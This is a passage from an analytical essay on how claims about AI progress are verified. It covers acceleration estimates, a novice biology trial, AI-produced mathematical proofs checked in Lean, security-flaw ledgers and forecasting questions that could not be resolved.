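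Scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. The 95% range is 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the present acceleration, but calls that judgement substantially uncertain.

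Unusually, METR's outside estimate was no lower than Anthropic's own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more six weeks earlier. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because METR worked largely from Anthropic's data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't judge that evidence for themselves.

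METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which are the ones benchmarks can score. AP (2026) opened its report with a broader claim, still unresolved, that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

### Novices in a laboratory

Some claims are about beginners rather than experts, especially the claim that AI could let untrained people do advanced biology. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran one of the largest trials of this claim, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The group randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone.

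Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but each difference could have been due to chance. With the tasks combined, AI made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial therefore counts against the claim that the models of mid-2025 made novices several times more successful, but it doesn't show whether they helped a little. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6% to 12%, a trial would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as Active Site had. The result also doesn't contradict Anthropic's judgement, a year later, that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help people with basic training, because the novices had much weaker models.

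## Discovery claims: proofs, software flaws and laboratory results

A claim that AI has discovered something needs no human baseline. Once a model has produced a proof or found a security flaw, outsiders only have to check the result. Some checks take a few minutes, while others take months and leave experts disagreeing.

### A counterexample anyone can compute

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a formula on social media that disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. He had found the formula with Anthropic's model Fable 5.

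The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures roughly how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map can be undone near that point. The conjecture is that a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can be undone everywhere at once by another polynomial map. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) gives the full statement.

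Alpöge's map turns three numbers into three others. Checking it takes two calculations. The first is to compute the determinant from nine derivatives and confirm that everything except a constant cancels. The second is to apply the map to three different points and confirm that the result is the same each time. Such a map has no inverse, because that result could have come from any of the three points.

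Several people soon confirmed both calculations with symbolic algebra, numerical methods and exact fractions, according to 李's Chinese news report, *Fable“证伪”雅可比猜想，一纸公式破解百年数学难题！*. Tao published his explanation a day after the announcement. He noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, although a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

The news report still described the conjecture as officially open, because the result had no preprint or peer review and earlier disproofs had failed. That caution makes sense for a long argument, but this one consists only of the two calculations. 李 also recalls that the mathematician Yitang Zhang's doctoral work on the same conjecture relied on another result that turned out to be false, which invalidated the work. A proof can fail at any step it relies on, so checking one usually means checking every step.

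### What Lean checks and what people still have to read

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. Translating an ordinary proof into Lean, known as formalising it, used to be slow work for specialists. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) writes that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now formalise the proofs in their own papers.

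When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is proved, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A short Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

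People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could get a proof of the statement past the kernel. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous. If someone wrote a version that covered only even values of n, Lean would accept a correct proof of it, and a careless reader might think the proof covered every n.

The amount of reading varies greatly. One of OpenAI's results about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, has a formal statement of nine lines. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently formalised, the relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines. According to Xena, nobody is known to claim to have checked all of them carefully, and the best evidence that they are correct is that Axiom's proof works. The proof is good evidence that the list of groups isn't missing any, because the theorem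 would be false if it were. It is weaker evidence that the list contains nothing extra, because a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove.

Running the kernel can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic's formalisation of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines, and Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory. He could check the proof only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

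The kernel itself can also have bugs, and AI models became good at finding them in 2026. In response, Lean now comes with four additional kernels, as its creator describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Anyone can now recheck a proof with programs that are unlikely to share the same bug. One of these kernels, con-leche, has a formal proof that its checking rules are consistent, and it can recheck Lean's entire mathematical library in about 100 seconds. In *Riemann con leche*, its creator writes that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to (Breitner, 2026).

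In November mathematicians used con-leche to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Pagel (*What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page note on 20 November, along with 17 million lines of Lean that he had produced with Anthropic's Claude. Reading them at one line per second would take more than six months without sleep. Yet by 2 December a survey of open problems by djbinder (*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026) treated the hypothesis as proved. The proof was settled this quickly because people had to read only a tiny part of it.

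### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's mass release on 6 October 2026 included both formalised proofs and proofs that only an expert could check. The company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000.

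The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 234, and solutions to special cases of another 27%. A single correct proof confirms that the model can solve open problems, but confirming the implied success rate of about 6% for full solutions requires knowing how many of the other proofs are correct.

OpenAI said it had formalised the main results of 300 of the 719 manuscripts left after the withdrawals, or 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Xena later counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. If each theorem corresponds to one manuscript, Lean has checked the main result of roughly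 250 manuscripts, or 35%.

Those 250 are proved as stated in Lean. By 12 November nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the papers, although Xena saw no reason to expect problems. Most of the other manuscripts depend on experts to check them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the computer-science results, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

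The first issue appeared within a day. One manuscript had a sign error that invalidated one of its arguments. The error also invalidated a construction used in two other manuscripts, so OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October. None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions, as 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reports. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for research at this level.

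Three of the about 420 manuscripts without a full formalisation were withdrawn, a rate of 0.7%. The true error rate is probably higher, because experts can't have read more than a few manuscripts closely in a day. The withdrawals also show how errors spread among papers that rely on one another. The 62-page manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new papers from the release. If each of the three papers had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be 86%.

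### Which manuscripts came first

The most famous results attracted attention first. By 10 October an outsider had rechecked the Lean proof of the new zeta-function result, which rules out part of the region where the Riemann hypothesis could fail. The result was important and checking it took little effort, so we can't tell from this case whether importance or ease mattered more. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis six weeks later confirmed the result for the zeta function by a different argument.

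OpenAI's faster method of matrix multiplication was also checked early, although many researchers had expected an even faster method to exist. Outside researchers had re-proved it by late November, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The claim in Maier's title also includes a second part, that no method can have a lower exponent. OpenAI released its own proof of this second part on 24 November, with the exponent formalised in Lean.

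Other mathematicians started with whatever was closest to their own work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses from the first days, Roman Sauer writes that a method he had often used appeared in the solutions to two completely different problems. Readers who know the methods are well placed to find mistakes, but a result may wait much longer to be checked if no specialist works on similar problems. Signal Desk reports that mathematicians expect to need years to make sense of the release.

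If a specialist needed two weeks per manuscript, one person would take 840 weeks, or about 17 working years, to read all 420. At $60 an hour, each reading would cost $4,800, several times the highest estimate for producing a result. Many specialists could share the work, but few people are qualified to read any particular paper.

Not everyone wants to do this reading. The Association for Human Mathematics objected that mathematicians hadn't asked for the work and urged them to stop cooperating with OpenAI. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, notes that the group doesn't represent the whole field, and he expects the ideas to be useful if people understand them. But if many specialists refused, the unformalised papers would stay unresolved for longer, however good they were.

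Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the effort of writing a paper used to work as a rough filter. AI has made papers much easier to produce, but not correspondingly easier to check. If checkers have a fixed budget, they check a smaller share of papers as the number grows. Ma doubts that better AI alone will solve this, because each new paper still needs its own check and anyone can keep submitting unreliable ones.

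This describes the unformalised manuscripts well, but the formalised ones much less so. With Lean, the author does most of the work by formalising the proof once, and every later reader can recheck it by running a program. Ma proposes a similar approach for other sciences, in which each paper's claims, evidence and assumptions are mapped so that reviewers can examine one link at a time. The map would make papers easier to inspect, but it couldn't certify them as Lean certifies proofs, because most scientific claims depend on evidence from the world rather than on axioms.

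### Do results that are easy to check dominate?

Counterexamples don't seem to make up an unusually large share of AI's mathematical results, though they should if AI succeeded mainly where checking is easy. Among the 300 most-discussed open problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's release was similar, at 78 of 372 (21%).

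This is good evidence against the idea that AI mostly succeeds by finding counterexamples, but it doesn't show that AI finds fewer of them than people do. Even if AI had resolved 100 of the 300 problems, the 95% margin of error on a 20% share would be about eight percentage points either way, a range that includes 25%. AI and people also solved different problems, and some problems have no counterexample.

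The comparison is a weaker test of how much ease of checking matters, because some counterexamples are hard to check. One of OpenAI's manuscripts describes a counterexample to the conjecture that any shape whose copies fill three-dimensional space can also fill it in a repeating pattern. Refuting the conjecture requires a proof that no repeating pattern works, which can't be established by trying a few arrangements. Meanwhile, a long general proof can be easy to check if it comes with Lean code. About 35% of the manuscripts have such code for their main result, so whether a result is a counterexample is a poor indicator of how easy it is to check.

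A better test would compare announced results with those that outsiders have confirmed. Counterexamples make up 21% of the results OpenAI announced. If they made up, say, 40% of those confirmed by the end of the year, that would suggest that ease of checking affects which results get confirmed. The comparison would have to account for how famous each problem is and whether the result came with Lean code.

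Even that test would cover only mathematics, where most checks require no equipment beyond a computer. It couldn't show whether the longer time needed to confirm discoveries in biology or chemistry is part of the reason AI's known discoveries cluster in mathematics.

### Software flaws that the public can't yet test

A security flaw can be as easy to check as a counterexample. The finder supplies an input that makes a program crash or reveal private data, and the maintainers run the program on that input. But publishing the input would also help attackers, so finders usually follow coordinated disclosure. They tell the maintainers privately and publish the details only after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days.

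Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed it critically. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026), the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

Only 4% of these reported flaws had fixes, but that percentage is a poor measure of how many reports are right. A maintainer may confirm a flaw in ten minutes and then need weeks to repair it without breaking something else. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and a model can send them reports far faster than they can deal with them. If all 217 fixes were for real flaws and nothing else were known, the share of reports describing real flaws could be anywhere from 4% to 100%.

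The fixed flaws may not be typical of those reported, because maintainers may start with the most serious reports or the easiest repairs. The number of fixed flaws is better evidence about whether AI is already making software safer, since even a correct report doesn't protect users until someone fixes the flaw.

The uncertainty should shrink as deadlines pass and more details become public. Until then, a finder can publish a hash, a short code computed from the text of the report. Once the report comes out, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the report existed when the hash was published and hasn't changed since. This doesn't prove that the flaw is real, but it prevents a finder from quietly rewriting a report that turned out to be wrong.

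### Cryptographic weaknesses without a published method

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says that the companies made their discoveries separately and told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

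*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The claim therefore has support from outside the companies, but nobody else can repeat the check. Both companies also brought forward their switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027, which is some further evidence, since they would be unlikely to take on that expense if they doubted the findings.

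The public knows much less about how serious the weaknesses are. According to Bloomingbit (December 2026) in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, the Financial Times reported that they don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The weaknesses could still be serious in many other ways.

A company can sometimes show that it has broken an encryption algorithm without explaining how, by decrypting a secret message that an outsider has encrypted. Doing that here would reveal which algorithm is weak, and this might be enough of a clue for an attacker with a capable model. It would also work only if the attack were practical. A method that cut the time needed to break a code from a billion years to a million would be a real discovery, but nobody could demonstrate it by decrypting a message.

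### Forty-one new materials

Mathematics alone can't check a claim in chemistry, even if the company publishes everything. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) describes A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California. Computer calculations had predicted that 58 compounds should be stable, but the researchers had to test whether A-Lab could make them. Software chose the recipes, and robots mixed the powders and heated them. After 17 days the researchers reported 41 successes.

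Working out what the robots had made was harder. X-rays scatter from a crystal in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and a machine-learning program used these patterns to identify each product. But two similar arrangements can produce almost the same pattern.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) checked the published patterns by hand and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. The predictions had given each element its own positions in the crystal, but in the known compounds different elements share positions at random.

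Their paper came out in March 2024, a little over three months after the original. They could work that quickly because they reinterpreted existing measurements instead of making the compounds again. Establishing whether some of the compounds are new may require neutron diffraction, which can distinguish certain elements that are hard to tell apart with X-rays. Checking even one compound this way takes a lot of effort, because it requires a fresh sample and time at a research reactor or particle accelerator.

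## Forecasting questions that could not be settled

A forecasting question specifies what will be checked before anyone knows the result. For example, someone might ask whether an AI system will score above 90% on a certain test before 2027. People give their probabilities, and at the end of 2026 somebody has to find the answer. If nobody can, the forecasts can't be scored. Old forecasting questions are therefore a useful source of claims about AI that people wanted to settle but couldn't.

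### How a question gets its answer

Metaculus is a website where thousands of people forecast events. Any user can propose a question, but only the site's administrators can resolve it by declaring the outcome. They follow the question's resolution criteria, which define what counts as a Yes and often name the source to be used. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract because forecasters accept them when they take part.

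Most yes-or-no questions resolve Yes or No, but Metaculus also has two results that carry no score. It resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when the facts are too uncertain, for example because news reports conflict. It resolves a question as "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them. Until April 2023 it used "Ambiguous" for both. Both results are annulments in the broad sense of ending a question without a scored answer.

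These labels don't distinguish between four quite different failures:

- **An ambiguous question.** In 2016 two people bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish of cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes how they ended up needing an arbiter, because it was unclear what counted as "regularly" or as a "restaurant".
- **A missing source.** The question is clear, but the organisation that was supposed to publish the answer doesn't. Metaculus usually looks for an equivalent source before giving up.
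- **A test nobody ran.** The answer depends on a measurement that somebody could have made but didn't.
- **An abolished category.** The question asks how a company or government will classify something, and the classification no longer exists.

When a forecasting question couldn't be settled because nobody ran the test, more money would often have fixed the problem. Money might also sometimes replace a missing source, but it can't bring back a category that was abolished, and an ambiguous question mostly needs better wording.

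A fifth kind of failure is hard to notice because the question still resolves. If a question asks whether an AI system will publicly do something by a deadline, and nobody stages a demonstration, it resolves No. Metaculus acknowledges that a heavy burden of proof, or a need for substantial research to show that something happened, "tips the scales" towards No. It accepts some such questions if there is a clear way to reach either answer.

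Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will have some ability by the deadline, and a 50% chance that someone will demonstrate it if so. The right forecast is 40%, and a reader who takes this as the chance that AI will have the ability will be badly misled. If a is the chance of the ability and d the chance of a demonstration, the chance that the ability exists after the question has resolved No is

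a(1 − d) / (1 − ad)

which is 67% in this example. If a demonstration had been 95% likely, as it might be for a famous benchmark, the figure would be only 17%. A No is therefore strong evidence about tests that everyone runs and weak evidence about tests that hardly anyone runs.

### Thirteen minutes per question

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) compared Metaculus' historical annulment rate, which they put at about 8%, with the rate for questions written by AI agents. The agents drafted 14,073 questions in autumn 2025, and 1,499 remained after filtering. Other agents resolved those in January 2026.

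To check the results, the researchers hired an expert forecaster to resolve 100 of the questions by hand with some help from AI. This took an average of 13 minutes per question and up to 55 minutes for the hardest. At that rate, resolving all 1,499 by hand would take about 325 hours.

The expert concluded that three of the 100 questions needed to be annulled, all because data were unavailable. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. In the other two, the sources named in the question didn't publish the required figures. Three cases aren't enough to show that missing data cause most annulments, since all three could plausibly have had this cause even if it accounted for only about 40% of annulments.

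The AI agents annulled one of those three questions and gave the other two a Yes or a No. Across the full set they annulled five questions, or 0.3%, a tenth of the rate the expert found. Three of the agents ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They would have annulled none without a fourth agent that settled their disagreements. A platform that relied on agents like these could report fewer annulments without settling any more questions.

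The agents also had trouble confirming that something had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five names linked to Venezuela to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they took a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. It is easy to make the same mistake about AI, because an ability nobody has tested doesn't appear in search results either.

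These figures cover all subjects together, so they don't show how often questions about AI fail. Bosse and colleagues sorted their questions into 12 topics, including court cases, hurricanes and financial markets, but AI isn't one of them. Metaculus' rate for AI questions could be much higher than its overall 8%. If a tenth of its questions were about AI, and it annulled 26% of those and 6% of the rest, the overall rate would still be 8%.

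Both rates also come from questions that had been screened for ease of resolution. Bosse and colleagues told their agents to write questions that a person could resolve within about ten minutes, and kept only those that another agent was very certain an AI could resolve. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* describe a policy of rejecting questions that would take administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough to justify the effort.

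These limits apply to the work of looking up an answer, which may be far less than the work of producing it. An administrator could spend five minutes reading the result of a laboratory trial with 153 novices, but only if someone else had paid to run it. A question can therefore seem easy to resolve when Metaculus accepts it and still go unanswered because nobody runs the test.

### Eleven questions about 2025

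A survey by AI Digest, which publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, shows how these problems affect questions about AI. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. They answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, and Epoch AI later published the results. For the four questions about OpenAI's risk ratings, the forecast is the median probability that respondents gave to Yes.

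| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score on Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Best score on OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Best score on FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI rates a model Medium or higher on cybersecurity | 60% | Yes |
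| OpenAI rates a model High or higher on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 30% | Yes |
| OpenAI rates a model High or higher on persuasion | 40% | No answer |
| OpenAI rates a model Medium or higher on autonomy | 65% | Yes |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

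Only one of the eleven questions went unanswered, which is close to Metaculus' historical rate. But some of the ten answers are much weaker than others.

The RE-Bench question was about the best average score on the benchmark's original seven tasks. On each task, the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. The final figure, Gemini 3 Pro's 1.13, covers only five tasks. Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if someone had evaluated them. Price alone probably doesn't explain the missing results, since one of the best runs of 2024 cost only about $1,300.

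The missing tasks leave a wide range of possible scores even for Gemini 3 Pro. Its average of 1.13 on five tasks is a total of 5.65 points. Epoch AI lists estimated maximum scores for all seven tasks, and the two highest add up to 5.04. If the model did no worse than the starting code on the two missing tasks, and no better than those two maximums, its average over all seven would be between 0.81 and 1.53. The median forecast of 1.1 is close to the five-task average, but it would be right for this model only if the model averaged about 1.0 on the two missing tasks.

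The result can be defended because the question was about the best score "achieved", and an untested model hasn't achieved one. That reading is fair, but it doesn't resolve the problem of the two missing tasks. The figure also doesn't rule out that a stronger model could have scored considerably higher at the end of 2025. Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2024) used the same wording, and its 16 forecasters expected a score of 0.933.

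The persuasion question failed for a different reason. The question was whether OpenAI would report a High risk that one of its models, before any safeguards, could change people's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework. After that, no test could have settled the question, because it was about OpenAI's rating. Researchers could still study whether AI models had become dangerously persuasive, but the survey didn't directly cover that.

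The same revision affected the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, because OpenAI replaced that category with one for biological and chemical capabilities. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected both questions to resolve as ambiguous, but this one later resolved Yes. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met the old standard for a High rating because it could meaningfully help people with basic training. The new category was similar enough to the old one to judge the question, whereas persuasion had no replacement category. However, a question about a company's rating can resolve Yes even if the company assigned the rating only as a precaution.

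The cybersecurity and autonomy questions avoided the problem only because OpenAI's models had reached the required levels before April. If progress had been a few months slower, the revision might have left all four rating questions in doubt.

Even some of the benchmark results are hard to compare with the forecasts. OSWorld's creators changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the survey's respondents were partly forecasting scores on a version of the test that no longer existed by December. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. For FrontierMath, respondents who answered after o3's announcement saw a score from OpenAI's tests, while the final result came from Epoch AI's tests, which often give lower scores.

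According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland was in charge of deciding how much such differences mattered, so he stayed anonymous on the survey's leaderboard. This was a sensible precaution, because another resolver could reasonably have annulled the RE-Bench question, which would have left two of the survey's eleven questions (18%) unanswered.

### Two annulments on Metaculus

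The Metaculus question *When will an AI program be better than humans* was about forecasting on Metaculus itself. Its 185 forecasters gave a combined estimate of August 2032, but Metaculus annulled the question, which under the site's definitions means that the question or one of its assumptions was at fault. The label doesn't identify the fault, but "better than humans" could mean better than a typical user, the best professionals or everyone's forecasts combined.

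A newer question on Metaculus asks whether any AI system will beat a team of human professionals in a forecasting tournament before 2030. In June 2026 forecasters put the chance at 98%. This claim was hard to settle, but it is now much easier to check because the comparison is more specific and Metaculus regularly tests AI forecasters against professionals in its FutureEval programme. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the professionals were still ahead of individual AI systems as of May.

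The other annulled question, Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), asked whether the government would find, before 2026, that an AI model had used at least 10²⁶ operations in training. The 31 forecasters put the chance at 90%. An executive order from October 2023 had required companies to report training runs above that size, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. This removed the most obvious way for the government to make such a finding and may explain the annulment, though the label again includes no reason.

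If that is what happened, the cost of a test was not the obstacle, because developers know roughly how much computing they use and the government had stopped requiring them to report it. A later question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), concerns a threshold ten times higher. Its background text cites Epoch AI's public estimates and notes that the exact figures are often proprietary. Outside estimates make a question like this easier to resolve, but the answer can only be as accurate as the estimates.

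A light-hearted 2025 contest question about an AI placing a Starbucks order was annulled. This disappointed a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten, who concluded that the hardest part is writing a question with all the necessary exceptions.

### Waiting for a demonstration

One of Metaculus' most popular AI questions may stay open long after AI can meet all its requirements. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) has about 1,700 forecasters. It requires a single system to pass four tests: a conversation test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize's silver medal, a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to, an American university entrance exam and a classic Atari video game.

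According to Metaculus (2023), the question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that it can meet the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote. A developer could therefore settle the question with fairly little effort, but it has little commercial reason to test a new model on an old video game.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick considered three of the four parts complete in February, with only the Atari game left. He credits the conversation test to GPT-4.5, the pronoun puzzles to GPT-3 and the exam to GPT-4, but the question requires a single system. A current model could probably pass all three, but somebody would have to run the tests or persuade the judges that they were unnecessary.

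The conversation test is especially awkward because the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, last took place in 2019. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) resolved as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. The question about weakly general AI can still resolve because another organisation could hold a similar test.

In late October 2025 forecasters expected the question to resolve in October 2027. By June 2026, about eight months later, their estimate had slipped by eight months to June 2028. Models improved quickly over that period, so forecasters may now be thinking more about when someone will run the tests than about when AI will be able to pass them. They may also doubt that a general-purpose model can learn the Atari game under the question's conditions.

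The Metaculus question can wait because its scheduled resolution date is in 2200. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, had a much nearer deadline. Its creator said he would resolve it No on 1 January 2026 unless he felt that the criteria had been met. One trader asked him to suppose that nobody had tried the Loebner test. In that case, the Metaculus question would stay open, but the Manifold question could resolve No.

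People who grade predictions have to make similar decisions. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor marks a warning that AI would gain very dangerous capabilities that year as "likely false", because there was no strong indication that it was true. She accepts Gary Marcus' prediction that no single system would solve more than four of a set of difficult tasks, but cites no test of any system on those tasks. Both verdicts may well be right, but they rest on weaker evidence than her verdict on a forecast of 75% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, for which she cited a best score of 37.2%.

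A grader can also record that an ability is probably there but unproven, which a yes-or-no result would leave out. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster assessed her own ten predictions in August, with a lot of help from AI models. She thought AI could probably do one of the tasks with a good scaffold, although nobody had shown it under her strict criteria.

### Questions built around a leaderboard

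Question writers can avoid most of these problems by choosing a source that will almost certainly publish an answer. Metaculus recommends using numbers that a reliable public source releases regularly, and naming a second source in case the first stops. In 2026 it asked forecasters to predict the highest score on Artificial Analysis's index on 31 August and the highest scores on several AI benchmarks before September. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) directs readers to a named column of the ARC Prize leaderboard.

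These questions take minutes to resolve because somebody else has already paid for the tests. They also give forecasters regular feedback on their accuracy, which vague questions about AI's importance can't. A narrow question with a precise answer is often more useful than a broader one that is annulled.

But some of the most important claims have no leaderboard. Testers don't regularly publish how much a new model would help a novice make a weapon, how much time it saves experienced programmers, or whether it fails less than once in a thousand attempts at a task. Writers who want a question that is sure to resolve have to leave these out or use a substitute, such as a company's own risk rating. A substitute can easily disappear, as happened with the persuasion question.

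Some question writers openly exclude claims they can't resolve. The creator of Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026*, a market based on a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, invites suggestions but says he will avoid questions that are impossible to resolve accurately. This spares traders a dispute, but the excluded claims never become questions, so no count of annulled questions includes them.

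Leaderboards can also fail to settle a forecasting question reliably. A question tied to the paused Holistic Agent Leaderboard or to METR's longest time horizons might still get an answer, but the number could be out of date or too imprecise to mean much.

For questions that could be among the most important 1% on the site, Metaculus can also appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group with the authority to decide the answer. This makes an ambiguous result less likely, because the council can interpret messy evidence. But it doesn't produce new evidence, so it can't fully make up for a test that nobody has run.

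The 2026 edition of the AI Digest survey again asks about benchmark scores and revenue, along with public opinion and "uplift", the boost people get from using AI. Uplift will probably be the hardest to resolve, since METR had trouble measuring it among programmers.

### The count that is missing

Nobody seems to have published a count of annulments by subject or by the cost of resolving the question. The cases above show that these failures happen to questions about AI, but without such a count we can't tell whether they happen more often than in other fields or whether high costs cause them.

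The count wouldn't be hard to make. Researchers could draw random samples of old questions, one about AI and one about other subjects. Two people who didn't know the results would estimate what it would cost to answer each question, including any test needed. The researchers would then compare the annulment rates of cheap and expensive questions within each sample, so that a difference between AI and other fields wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of cost.

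The researchers would have to leave out annulments made by design. Metaculus has pairs of conditional questions, one for each possible answer to an earlier question, and it always annuls the one whose condition doesn't come true. For example, *US restricts compute before 2026* resolved No, so Metaculus annulled the question that assumed a Yes. If 100 of 1,000 questions belonged to such pairs, this rule alone would add five percentage points to the annulment rate.

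If 8% of easy-to-check questions and 16% of hard-to-check ones could not be settled, the sample would need about 260 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 13 minutes per question, one person could read them all in about 110 hours. Finding enough hard-to-check questions might be harder, because platforms reject many of them.

Counting only annulments would still miss the questions that resolved No by default. For each No, the researchers would have to record whether someone had tried the task and failed or nobody had tried. They would also need the proposals that moderators rejected as too much work to resolve. If costly questions had few annulments but many rejected proposals and many No resolutions where nobody had tried the task, a low annulment rate would be weak evidence that forecasters can settle costly claims about AI.

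## How the gaps distort estimates of AI progress, and how to correct for them

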